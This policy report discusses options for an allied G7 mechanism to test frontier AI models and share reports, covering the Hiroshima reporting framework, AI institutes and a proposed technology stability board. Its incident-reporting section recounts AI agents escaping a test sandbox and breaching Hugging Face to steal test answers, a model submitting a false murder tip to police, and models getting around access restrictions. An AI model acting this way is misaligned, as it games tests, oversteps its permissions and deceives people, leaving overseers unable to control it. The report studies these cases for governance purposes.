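# What allied governments need in order to test advanced AI and report on it together

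## What an allied testing and reporting mechanism would do, and what exists in 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, most of the leading ones in the United States, and people in every allied country use them. Allied governments want to know what a new model can do, and how it might go wrong, before it causes trouble, but few can find this out alone. In 2026 the G7, a group of seven large democracies and the European Union, began to discuss a shared way to find out. By September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Canada proposes a standing technology stability board.

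An allied mechanism is a standing arrangement for G7 or similar governments to test advanced AI models and share reports on them. As of December 2026, the G7 does not have one. Some of the parts exist, but different bodies hold them, and several texts discuss combining them.

### Four different jobs

People who call for an allied mechanism often have different tasks in mind. It could test models, collect reports from companies, review what governments do, or warn of incidents, and a body that does one of these well may be useless at another.

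An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) of what government testers agree on, gives a fair account of the work. Evaluators first decide which claim the test should check. They then choose between drawing out the model's best performance, called elicitation, and measuring what an ordinary user would see. They read transcripts to catch faults in the test itself. Finally, they report the result with its uncertainty and enough detail about the method for others to repeat the test.

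Testing of this kind can measure how quickly AI capabilities are growing. The UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks frontier models reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Most of the newest models were well above that trend. At that rate, the length increases roughly fivefold in a year, so a finding that takes a year to reach an ally is badly out of date when it arrives.

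That is one reason governments want pre-release testing, in which outsiders evaluate a model before the developer releases it. This testing requires either the developer's consent or a law. To avoid repeating each other's tests, governments also need mutual recognition, an agreement to accept another country's result as it stands. An article in *G7 France*, a volume prepared for the 2026 summit, urged leaders to start with high-risk AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), for instance in cyber defence and military decision support.

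Collecting reports takes much less than testing. Governments need a common form and companies willing to fill it in truthfully, but they don't need access to the model. The G7 already has such a form in the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire in which organisations describe how they manage AI risk. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, runs it for the G7.

Peer review here means that governments regularly examine another government's conduct, rather than a model or a company, against an agreed standard. It cannot start until that standard exists. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the think tanks that advise the G7, called for common risk indicators and peer review within the Hiroshima process. In the same sentence, it called for wide participation by developers and civil society, so the peers T7 had in mind may include companies.

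Warnings need to arrive quickly. An incident report notifies an authority or the public that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. Narayan's statement to Parliament was partly about such cases. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute itself had all reported AI agents that took consequential actions their operators had not intended. In each case, people had set the task and then left the agent to work for hours or days with little supervision. An ally running the same model would want to hear of this within days. Some of that information may be secret and therefore subject to originator control, the rule that whoever supplies secret information decides who else may see it.

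Governments have not solved all of these problems at home, let alone between themselves. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and mandatory incident reporting. Britain opened the first of the AI institutes, but if it cannot compel developers to provide access or reports, it cannot do so on behalf of a joint body.

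### The G7 as a place to build

The G7 countries are the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy. The EU also takes part in the group's meetings, as it did when the foreign ministers met in Paris in November (G7, 2026). The group has no founding treaty, secretariat or staff of its own. Its declarations are political promises that no court enforces. National ministries, or a body such as the OECD that agrees to do the work, are responsible for carrying them out.

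A different member holds the G7 presidency each calendar year, hosts the meetings and leads the drafting. France has held it since 1 January 2026, and the French Economy Ministry says in *Présidence française du G7* (2026) that this puts the country at the centre of setting the group's priorities. The G7 digital and technology ministers confirmed in their declaration of 29 May (G7, 2026) that the United States takes over in 2027. The government with the most influence over the leading developers will then also decide how much time the G7 spends on testing their systems.

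The choice of agenda matters a good deal in the G7, which has no permanent staff. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, criticized the leaders who met in Canada in June 2025 for mostly leaving the governance of leading AI models out of their discussions. The G7 had launched its own AI process only two years earlier. A year after the Canada summit, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat in on a summit session.

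The G20 is the wider group and includes China. The United States hosts it in 2026, and the United Kingdom is due to follow in 2027. Different countries would then host the two forums, which may matter to anyone who wants to involve China in some of the work.

### The AI institutes and their Network

The people who could do the testing work for AI institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced AI. Their legal footing varies.

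- The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department. It has no statutory power over access to models, which means that it depends on agreements with developers.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Partnership on AI, in *PAI's recommendations for the G7 2025 summit*, welcomed its drive to help industry with standards, conduct evaluations and cooperate with allies.
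- The Canadian AI Safety Institute dates from November 2024, when the government created it inside the federal industry department.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. In October 2026 the chief cabinet secretary asked for a stronger institute and a review of the country's AI law, according to the prime minister's office in 首相官邸's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026).
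- France has INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security that links existing state bodies and has no separate legal personality.
- The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and works under the AI Act, which sets binding rules for general-purpose models.

Germany and Italy have no seat of their own in the club these bodies have formed, and take part through the EU.

That club is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members renamed it in December 2025. Six of its ten members also sit in the G7: the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France and the EU. The other four are Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The United Kingdom coordinates the Network in 2026 and has promised more detailed guidance on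 good practice by the end of the year.

The new name fits the work, which is about how to design, run and write up tests. Members have run joint exercises to develop these methods. According to UK AISI, they agree that evaluators should document their choices and make results repeatable in principle. They do not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be, and they have not settled how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and surroundings, rather than just the model. They also have not decided what evaluators should share or withhold when disclosing a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. A mechanism that passes findings between governments would need an answer to that last question from the start.

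Some members have gone further in pairs. Under the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, the British and Canadian institutes are to share information on frontier risks and capabilities, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. This does not commit them to joint testing, but it is a more definite plan for it than the G7's ministers produced in the same month.

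### What the G7 has agreed, step by step

The G7's work on AI began with copyright and disinformation. After a 2023 summit in Hiroshima, leaders agreed to create a ministerial forum on these issues by the end of that year, according to Global Government Forum's *G7 leaders ‘take stock’ of AI amid calls for shared governance standards*. This Hiroshima AI process produced a code of conduct for developers and later, under the Italian and Canadian presidencies, the reporting framework.

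The digital and technology ministers returned to the subject in Paris on 29 May 2026. In their declaration, they recognised risks from design flaws, weak cybersecurity, and people who might misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They praised the revised reporting framework and promised to start discussions, involving members of the Network and the OECD, on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. A framework is a company's or a government's procedure for judging risk, and two bodies with similar procedures can still run tests whose results cannot be compared. The ministers did not promise to compare test results or to exchange information on incidents.

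The subject became more urgent two weeks later, on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) argues that this made dependence on the United States a central issue at the summit, which opened at Evian three days later. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that, besides making formal pledges, leaders there discussed a trusted partners scheme that would give chosen countries access to restricted US models.

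The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), dated 17 June, makes its formal pledges on frontier models in one paragraph, and none of them assigns anyone to test a model. Leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of AI, in finance and beyond, with supervisors, banks and technology companies. They asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more with the G7's existing groups.

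The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) advises finance ministers and central bankers on threats to the financial system, so the information it shares in response to the request is likely to be about banks and payment networks. In line with that focus, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, then announced on 16 October that the G7 intends to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks to finance. Officials had set no date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

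Bitter credits the Evian leaders with something much bigger, a unanimous agreement on data sharing, "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models and "algorithmic systems". If that agreement covered frontier models, it would settle much of the argument over an allied mechanism. But Bitter names no statement as the source, and the words do not appear in the growth statement. One guess is that they come from a text on another subject, which might be social media. "Algorithmic systems" would naturally describe the platforms' feeds, and in May the French presidency had planned a scientific initiative on evaluating the digital services that minors use. Without the text, it would be unwise to assume that the G7 has agreed to joint testing.

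The latest step came on 20 October 2026, when the digital and technology ministers met online and the French chair issued a statement on the security of frontier models. Such a statement is the chair's account of a discussion, and it binds the other members even less than a joint declaration does. Japan's communications ministry released a provisional translation the next day. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), by the editor of a Japanese news site, goes through the statement in detail.

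On that account, ministers went further than in May. Their list of risks now included unintended model behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The chair also recorded that G7 members need to coordinate in identifying and understanding risks and incidents, and in sharing information about them. The summer's agent incidents probably explain both additions. Ministers also discussed what developers can do at every stage, including before release. For the practical work, though, they looked to existing bodies and arrangements: the Network, the international standards bodies, an OECD working party and the Hiroshima reporting framework, all in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts.

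The chair listed four existing G7 channels in a footnote. The digital and technology working group belongs to the digital ministers, the cyber expert group reports to finance ministers, and the Ise-Shima cyber group comes under the foreign ministers. The fourth, the cybersecurity working group, consists of national cybersecurity agencies. AI was one of its four priorities when it met in Paris on 27 May, according to *G7* (2026) by ANSSI, which hosted the meeting. If a frontier model were found to threaten banks, power grids and government networks at once, all four groups would have to deal with it.

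The one new idea in the text is therefore a dedicated high-level group to coordinate between these tracks, especially when something serious develops quickly and involves more than one of them. The chair presented it as one of several options members had been able to consider, and no one has decided to create it. 春夏冬 points out that Japan would first have to settle an arrangement across its own ministries before it could send anyone, and other members probably face the same problem. If the group were created, it would coordinate officials, while the institutes would continue to do the testing.

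Membership is also unsettled. The ministers want to draw on the Network's work, but four of its ten members were absent from the October discussion of AI security, which included only the G7 and the OECD. South Korea and Kenya joined the same meeting only for its other item, the protection of young people online. Australia and Singapore did not take part in the meeting.

There are four main views of what to build next. The first is that governments should start from company reports, because the Hiroshima framework is already operating. The second, which includes Canada's proposal, is that they should create a standing board like the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators watch for threats to the world's financial system. The third favors a coalition led by the United States, because Washington can open or close access to the most capable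 models. The fourth comes from critics of dependence on Washington, who want testing capacity that would survive a decision like the one of 12 June. Supporters of these views disagree mainly on five questions: who may test a model before release and see the findings, whether one government can rely on another's results, whether peer review works without legal force, what happens to shared arrangements when alliances shift, and whether a mechanism without China is enough.

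## The case for building on company reports

Japan and the OECD would extend the Hiroshima reporting framework. When the G7's digital ministers met in October 2026, Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told them that the Hiroshima process already serves as a common foundation for AI governance and should now respond quickly to new risks. 春夏冬, who reports the speech, openly says that this approach benefits Japan, which already helps to run the framework. If a new international body were created instead, countries would have to compete over its design and leadership. The argument for extending the framework does not depend on Japan's interest in it.

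The framework's main strength is that companies use it. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne 2025) criticises the framework at some length but acknowledges that no other transparency initiative had a comparable structure or comparable support from states and companies, including the leading American developers.

This approach also needs no new law. A company fills in the form and the OECD publishes it. Because the reports are public, originator control does not apply, and a ministry in Rome or Ottawa can read them without asking Washington for permission. The OECD does the administrative work, so reporting can continue when the G7 presidency changes hands.

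Because all the companies answer the same questions, a reader can in principle compare their practices. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a paper on the Hiroshima AI process (HAIP), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) add that reports about a whole company can show what documents about a single model leave out, such as who decides which risks matter. An outside tester who has a model for a few weeks would struggle to find that out.

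Supporters can also point to the process's reach. By August 2026, 69 countries and the EU had joined the Friends Group, a voluntary club of governments that back the process. That is far more than any G7 testing body could enrol at the start. Some companies also like the arrangement for commercial reasons. Salesforce argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the process reduces fragmentation between countries' demands.

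### How the framework works

The case for building on company reports rests on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. G7 leaders agreed to the code on 30 October 2023 as part of a package, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. It sets out 11 voluntary actions for developers, including identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly on what they do, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and working on technical standards.

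In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring whether companies apply the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries (*Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*, 2024). The final questionnaire opened on 7 February 2025.

The first version had 39 questions under seven headings: identifying risks, managing risks and securing systems, transparency about systems, governance and incidents, labelling of AI content, safety research, and wider human interests. Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI could answer if it was based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group now joined with the OECD's AI work), or another place that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

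The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out what happens to a report after that. The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the report comes from an eligible place, answers every question and has working links. They do not assess or verify the substance. They publish the report in full and list the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", with its name and logo. To stay listed, the organisation must file again at least every 12 months. The OECD can remove an organisation that misses this deadline, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts out of line with its own report.

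The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, keeping the seven headings but changing the form of the answers. Several questions now combine tick boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how they describe it. Model developers, application developers and deployers can each focus on the questions that fit their role, and the new version adds material on AI agents (OECD, 2026).

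Much of the revision targets small and medium-sized firms. The OECD presented it as a way to reach beyond large model developers to the many companies that build on their models or use them. That makes sense for spreading good habits, but it does less for an allied mechanism, which mainly needs full answers from the handful of companies at the frontier.

### Who has reported

The published figures for participation look inconsistent, mostly because they count different things.

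| Date | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 | First reports on the OECD's site |
| June 2025 | 20 | Participants so far, and the basis of the OECD's first analysis |
| Late November 2025 | 24 | Reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed |
| February 2026 | 25 | Participants after the Indian firm Infosys joined |
| May 2026 | More than 50 | Pledges to report under version 2.0 |
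| October 2026 | 31 | Reports under version 2.0 |

The first round produced 25 reports, but the OECD's September 2025 paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), covered only 20 organisations, according to its abstract. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026) gives 25 as the total for 2025 and says the earlier paper analysed those reports. That paper cannot have covered all of them, because Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026) lists Infosys as an addition since 2 December, after the paper came out.

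The 31 reports are those filed on the new form between June and September 2026. Organisations from the first round had to file again to be included, so the 31 are not simply the first 25 plus six new ones. The total is also well short of the 50 or more organisations that had pledged. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September to feed its next analysis, but now gives 15 January 2027 as the cut-off, so some of the others may still arrive.

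Japanese companies filed seven of the first 19 reports and still accounted for only seven when the total reached 31. As 春夏冬 points out, this means that Japan, the framework's main sponsor, supplied none of the growth. None of the 24 organisations in the first round by November 2025 came from the United Kingdom, France or Italy, according to Bogen and colleagues. France at least has since caught up in pledges, from organisations ranging from the model developer Mistral to RATP, which operates the Paris metro.

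Which frontier developers take part matters more than the total number of participants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all reported in the first wave. CAIDP's list for that wave does not include Meta, xAI or Mistral. For version 2.0, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere appear among the pledges, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do not. These are pledges rather than reports, and a company can report without having pledged. Anthropic and Google are also still involved in the process, as both are listed to help with seminars on AI governance and transparency under Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*. But Meta and xAI can ignore the reporting form without consequence, so it can miss the very developers an allied government would want to examine.

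### What the answers can tell a government

Encouragingly, OECD (2025) reported in September that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk. These included adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and AI tools that help staff understand how a model behaves.

The analysis could show that companies describe such methods, but not that the methods work or even that a company uses them as described, because the OECD had only the companies' own accounts. The 20 organisations had also volunteered, so they probably take risk management more seriously than most, or are at least more willing to discuss it. Perset and Fialho Esposito call their insights preliminary, which seems right.

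Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses from people in and around the field, and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Someone comparing two developers might therefore find a corporate policy in one report and a test of a specific system in the other.

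Most answers were also too general to check. Organisations wrote that they had safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. This was partly because many questions on the form asked only whether an organisation did something. The big model developers, whose answers allied governments need most, were not always the most forthcoming. Some answered briefly and referred readers to their own published documents, which they can change at any time.

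Version 2.0 deals with part of this. In December 2026 the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reported that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of those 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that look beyond the model to the tools, data and outside systems an agent can reach. These counts would have been hard to extract from the 2025 essays, and they give governments a specific gap to ask about. But they are still self-reported. A company that ticks a box after one meeting on the subject is counted the same as one with a full-time team, and readers can tell the two apart only if the free-text answers reveal the difference.

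### The objection that nobody marks the answers

da Mota and colleagues put the main complaint bluntly. An organisation that completes the whole form with wrong facts, or with an honest account of poor practice, still gets its logo on the OECD's page. The OECD states that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate, but companies presumably value it because customers may take it for something of the kind.

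They suggest two remedies. Governments could make reporting compulsory, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. The G7 could also set up a council of governments, companies and outside experts to review the reports, recommend better practice and advise on policy. The framework is very convenient because it needs no law. Compulsory reporting would give that up, although requiring reports in public contracts is a much smaller step than passing a statute.

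Defenders reasonably reply that the framework is meant to record and compare what organisations do, and that grading the answers could drive away the volunteers it depends on. Some evidence supports this worry. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and, according to Bogen and colleagues, met objections when they proposed to rank or score the reports. Filling in the form may also be useful in itself. Participants told the OECD that it helped them build skills and coordinate internally, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. Publication also gives rivals, journalists and former staff a chance to spot a false answer, after which the OECD can remove the company from its list.

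That last safeguard works only if someone finds the falsehood. The OECD does not look for falsehoods, and outsiders cannot easily find them when the answers are so general that almost any conduct would fit.

Bogen and colleagues propose a compromise that would take little effort. Companies should state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who checked them, when, and what the auditor found. The OECD would not have to judge anyone, and readers could give more weight to the audited parts.

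European law may supply another check. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the new questions with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the questions touch on matters that the EU rules cover, and 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly with the rules. *Bridging frameworks* emphasises that companies can reuse their paperwork. But the EU's AI Office may also hold, or be able to ask for, evidence to compare with the public answers to the questions that align, so a company would be unwise to give the two audiences different accounts.

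Allied governments can use the framework to learn which companies have procedures and roughly what kind, which helps them decide where to look. But the framework does not test models, and the reports contain very little information about whether a given model is dangerous.

### From annual reports to incident reports

The questionnaire covers how organisations handle incidents, but companies complete it only once a year, so it cannot replace incident reports, which have to go out soon after the event. For these, supporters of the Hiroshima approach could build on the common format that the OECD proposed in February 2025, which has 29 criteria that governments can adapt to their own laws. If Japan and Canada both used it, their records would have the same fields, though the format would not oblige anyone to send a report.

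Some laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents are those that lead to outcomes such as death, grave harm to health, property or the environment, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice gives companies between 2 and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

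California's threshold for mandatory incident reporting is high. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that laws in New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same way, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual injury, death or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

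Arnold and Llerena apply the definition to the most serious agent incident of the summer. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in a closed environment without internet access. The models found an unknown software flaw, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI explained its part five days later. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because nobody was hurt and it is debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI or just used every means they had. Even where the laws do apply, they require little more than a date and a short summary.

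Defenders of voluntary reporting would point out that OpenAI did explain itself. But Arnold and Llerena argue that companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, so a voluntary system may punish the openness it relies on.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

A much smaller case better shows what a shared allied channel would have to settle. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. It landed on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the form as if it were a witness and submitted it.

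Anthropic's Claude model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive. The instructions did not forbid sending forms.

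Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. The company told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". By these dates, the delay was 81 days, with 72 before Anthropic found the tip and nine more before it told the police.

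Whether this counts as an incident depends on the definition. No detective wasted time on it, so a definition limited to actual harm would leave it out. Wei and Heim, who study the design of AI incident reporting systems, also include events that could have caused harm, and a false witness statement in a murder case surely could have.

The threshold is harder to set. The tip falls outside California's definition, since nobody was injured and the model misled the police rather than its developer. It does not clearly fit the EU's list of serious harms either. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". On its own, the tip would hardly deserve an ally's attention. But Anthropic described it alongside other cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw,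 or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Allied governments whose citizens use the same models would want to know about that pattern.

To catch patterns without overwhelming anyone with reports, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report only events that would change what governments know about the risks, for instance because they were unexpected or exposed a failure of safeguards. Companies would need to give quick notice of the most serious events and send details once they had the problem under control. The rest could go into periodic reports, which the law might let companies combine and make anonymous. The Philadelphia tip would belong in a periodic report. On their view, events like the Hugging Face breach might too, although an ally running its own copy of the affected software might disagree.

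Legal time limits for reporting an incident, such as California's, start when the company discovers it. Anthropic told the police nine days after its discovery, so it would have met a 15-day limit, but the police would still have learned of the incident more than eleven weeks after it happened. Only a duty to monitor what models do during tests could have shortened the 72 days before discovery. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since it turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

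The remaining question is who should receive a company's report. Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House, but allied governments had no assured way to get the information before 9 October, when the company published it on its website. Under a shared channel, the company might report to one national authority, which would pass the report on to the others. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act already lets the European Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. They also find that some American state laws restrict what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, even with the federal government. The G7's ministers discussed sharing such information in October but have not yet agreed who would receive it.

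## The case for a standing board modelled on the Financial Stability Board

A standing board would receive incident warnings, and Canada wants one that would also examine models. In mid-September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney said that a global "technology stability" body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September, and on 22 September he talked to G7 counterparts about establishing a "technology stability board". According to The Canadian Press, Solomon says the board would evaluate AI models before companies release them.

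Carney knows the FSB well. He succeeded Mario Draghi as its chair in November 2011 and later began a second three-year term, according to WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman*. He was still chair when he looked back on the financial crisis ten years later in *True Finance* (Carney 2018). Euromoney described his early ambition in the headline *Carney aims to make FSB more than just a talking shop*. People will also worry that an AI board would be just a talking shop.

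The comparison starts with the 2008 financial crisis. Randal Quarles, who later chaired the Financial Stability Board, recounts in the foreword to its *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) how a few large institutions collapsed and economies all over the world suffered. The firms had taken excessive risks through products that few people understood, and the rules had not restrained them. A former central banker could easily recognise the same pattern in frontier AI.

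Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and current FSB chair, has made part of this argument. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready* quotes him on how a cyber crisis could spread between countries through shared infrastructure and common technology providers. A government that supervises only its own banks could miss a weakness in technology they all bought from the same supplier.

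This is a good reason for governments to watch a shared risk together, but a weaker one for a board that tests products, as Solomon's would, because the FSB does not test banks. National supervisors inspect them, and specialist committees write most of the detailed rules. The FSB coordinates this work and checks whether governments have done what they agreed to.

### What Canada has said since September

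At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, Carney urged governments to coordinate their oversight of AI, and proposed monitoring methods and the sharing of lessons from incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Euronews' headline was *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'* (2026). Carney had met Xi Jinping the day before. The Canadian account of that meeting records an agreement to strengthen cooperation but names no mechanism or timetable.

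On 3 December, Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that something needs to be set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity are urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

The message has become more urgent since September, but the design is not much clearer. Canada does not appear to have published a charter, a list of members or a budget for the board. The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) mentions two sums for related work, neither of them for a board: $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for safe AI development by the researcher Yoshua Bengio and his non-profit, LawZero.

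Membership is the largest gap. Solomon has raised AI safety with both the G7 and the G20, and Carney made his November appeal to a Pacific summit hosted by China. In June, Canada had also welcomed the idea of a coalition led by the United States, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Ottawa may care more about getting some mechanism than about which one. But the choice matters because a board of seven allies could discuss secret test results that a board including China could not.

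No other government seems to have publicly accepted or rejected the board. The closest to a response is the much smaller high-level coordinating group that the G7's digital ministers discussed in October. The American position on oversight in general was discouraging. On the day Solomon spoke to the G7, Canada and 19 other countries called at the UN General Assembly for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Washington might accept a board without legal force more easily than regulation, which is probably the best diplomatic argument for copying the FSB.

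### How the Financial Stability Board works

In 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up the Financial Stability Forum, where ministries, central banks and supervisors could exchange information about risks. The forum did not prevent the crash of 2008, and in April 2009 the G20 replaced it with the FSB, which had a broader mandate and more members, including China, India and Brazil.

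Canada can take some encouragement from this history, because seven governments started a modest forum and others joined when a crisis made the need obvious. But a modest forum may not be enough. Its members were already exchanging views before 2008 and still missed or underrated the danger.

The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and the bodies that set financial standards. It reaches about 70 more jurisdictions through six regional groups. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, hosts its small secretariat in Basel. The members agree on recommendations by consensus. Under the FSB's charter, its activities and decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations.

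The FSB therefore depends on what its members can do at home. If they agree that large banks should hold more capital against losses, each country's ministry or supervisor has to turn this into a rule and enforce it. The FSB then monitors progress and reports to the G20 and the public. Quarles stresses that members decide for themselves when and how to act, but that the FSB expects them to carry out measures they all agreed to.

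Quarles sees the FSB's special value in bringing together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and standard-setters. A similar board would help with AI. It could bring together the G7's four existing digital and cyber groups. The Network of AI institutes could then play roughly the role of the Basel Committee, which writes the international capital rules for banks. The Network would work out how to test AI, and the board would ask governments whether they had arranged the testing.

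### One review from February to October 2026

The FSB asks such questions mainly through peer reviews. A country review covers one member, and a thematic review covers how all members have handled one subject. Members accept these reviews as an obligation of membership, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, but they have some say in the timing. Spain, for example, volunteered for its turn in 2025, according to Finextra's *FSB recommends that Spanish financial sector further enhances its cyber resilience*.

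A thematic review that ended in October 2026, on the failure of very large banks, shows the routine. When such a bank fails, authorities try to wind it up or restructure it in an orderly way while its essential services keep running. Regulators call this resolution. The bank may run out of cash during resolution even if shareholders and creditors cover its losses. The FSB's members had agreed that governments should have temporary public funding ready as a last resort, known as a backstop, and the FSB had published guiding principles for it in 2016.

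On 23 February 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published the terms of its *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026). The reviewers were to find out how far each member had got in setting up a backstop, whether these arrangements would work in practice without encouraging banks to take more risks, and what members could learn from each other. The terms also excluded some topics, such as banks' own cash reserves, which other FSB work covers.

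Most of the evidence came from a questionnaire to the member governments. The public had until 31 March to send comments, which the FSB would publish unless the sender objected. The terms also allowed for round tables with officials and companies. The reviewers could recommend actions but not set new policy.

The FSB published the report on 9 October. Three days later Bailey sent it to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors ahead of their meeting in Bangkok. Basar (2026) reports in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that the reviewers had found gaps in members' arrangements. This was unsurprising, as Quarles's team had listed incomplete funding arrangements among the FSB's unfinished business a year earlier.

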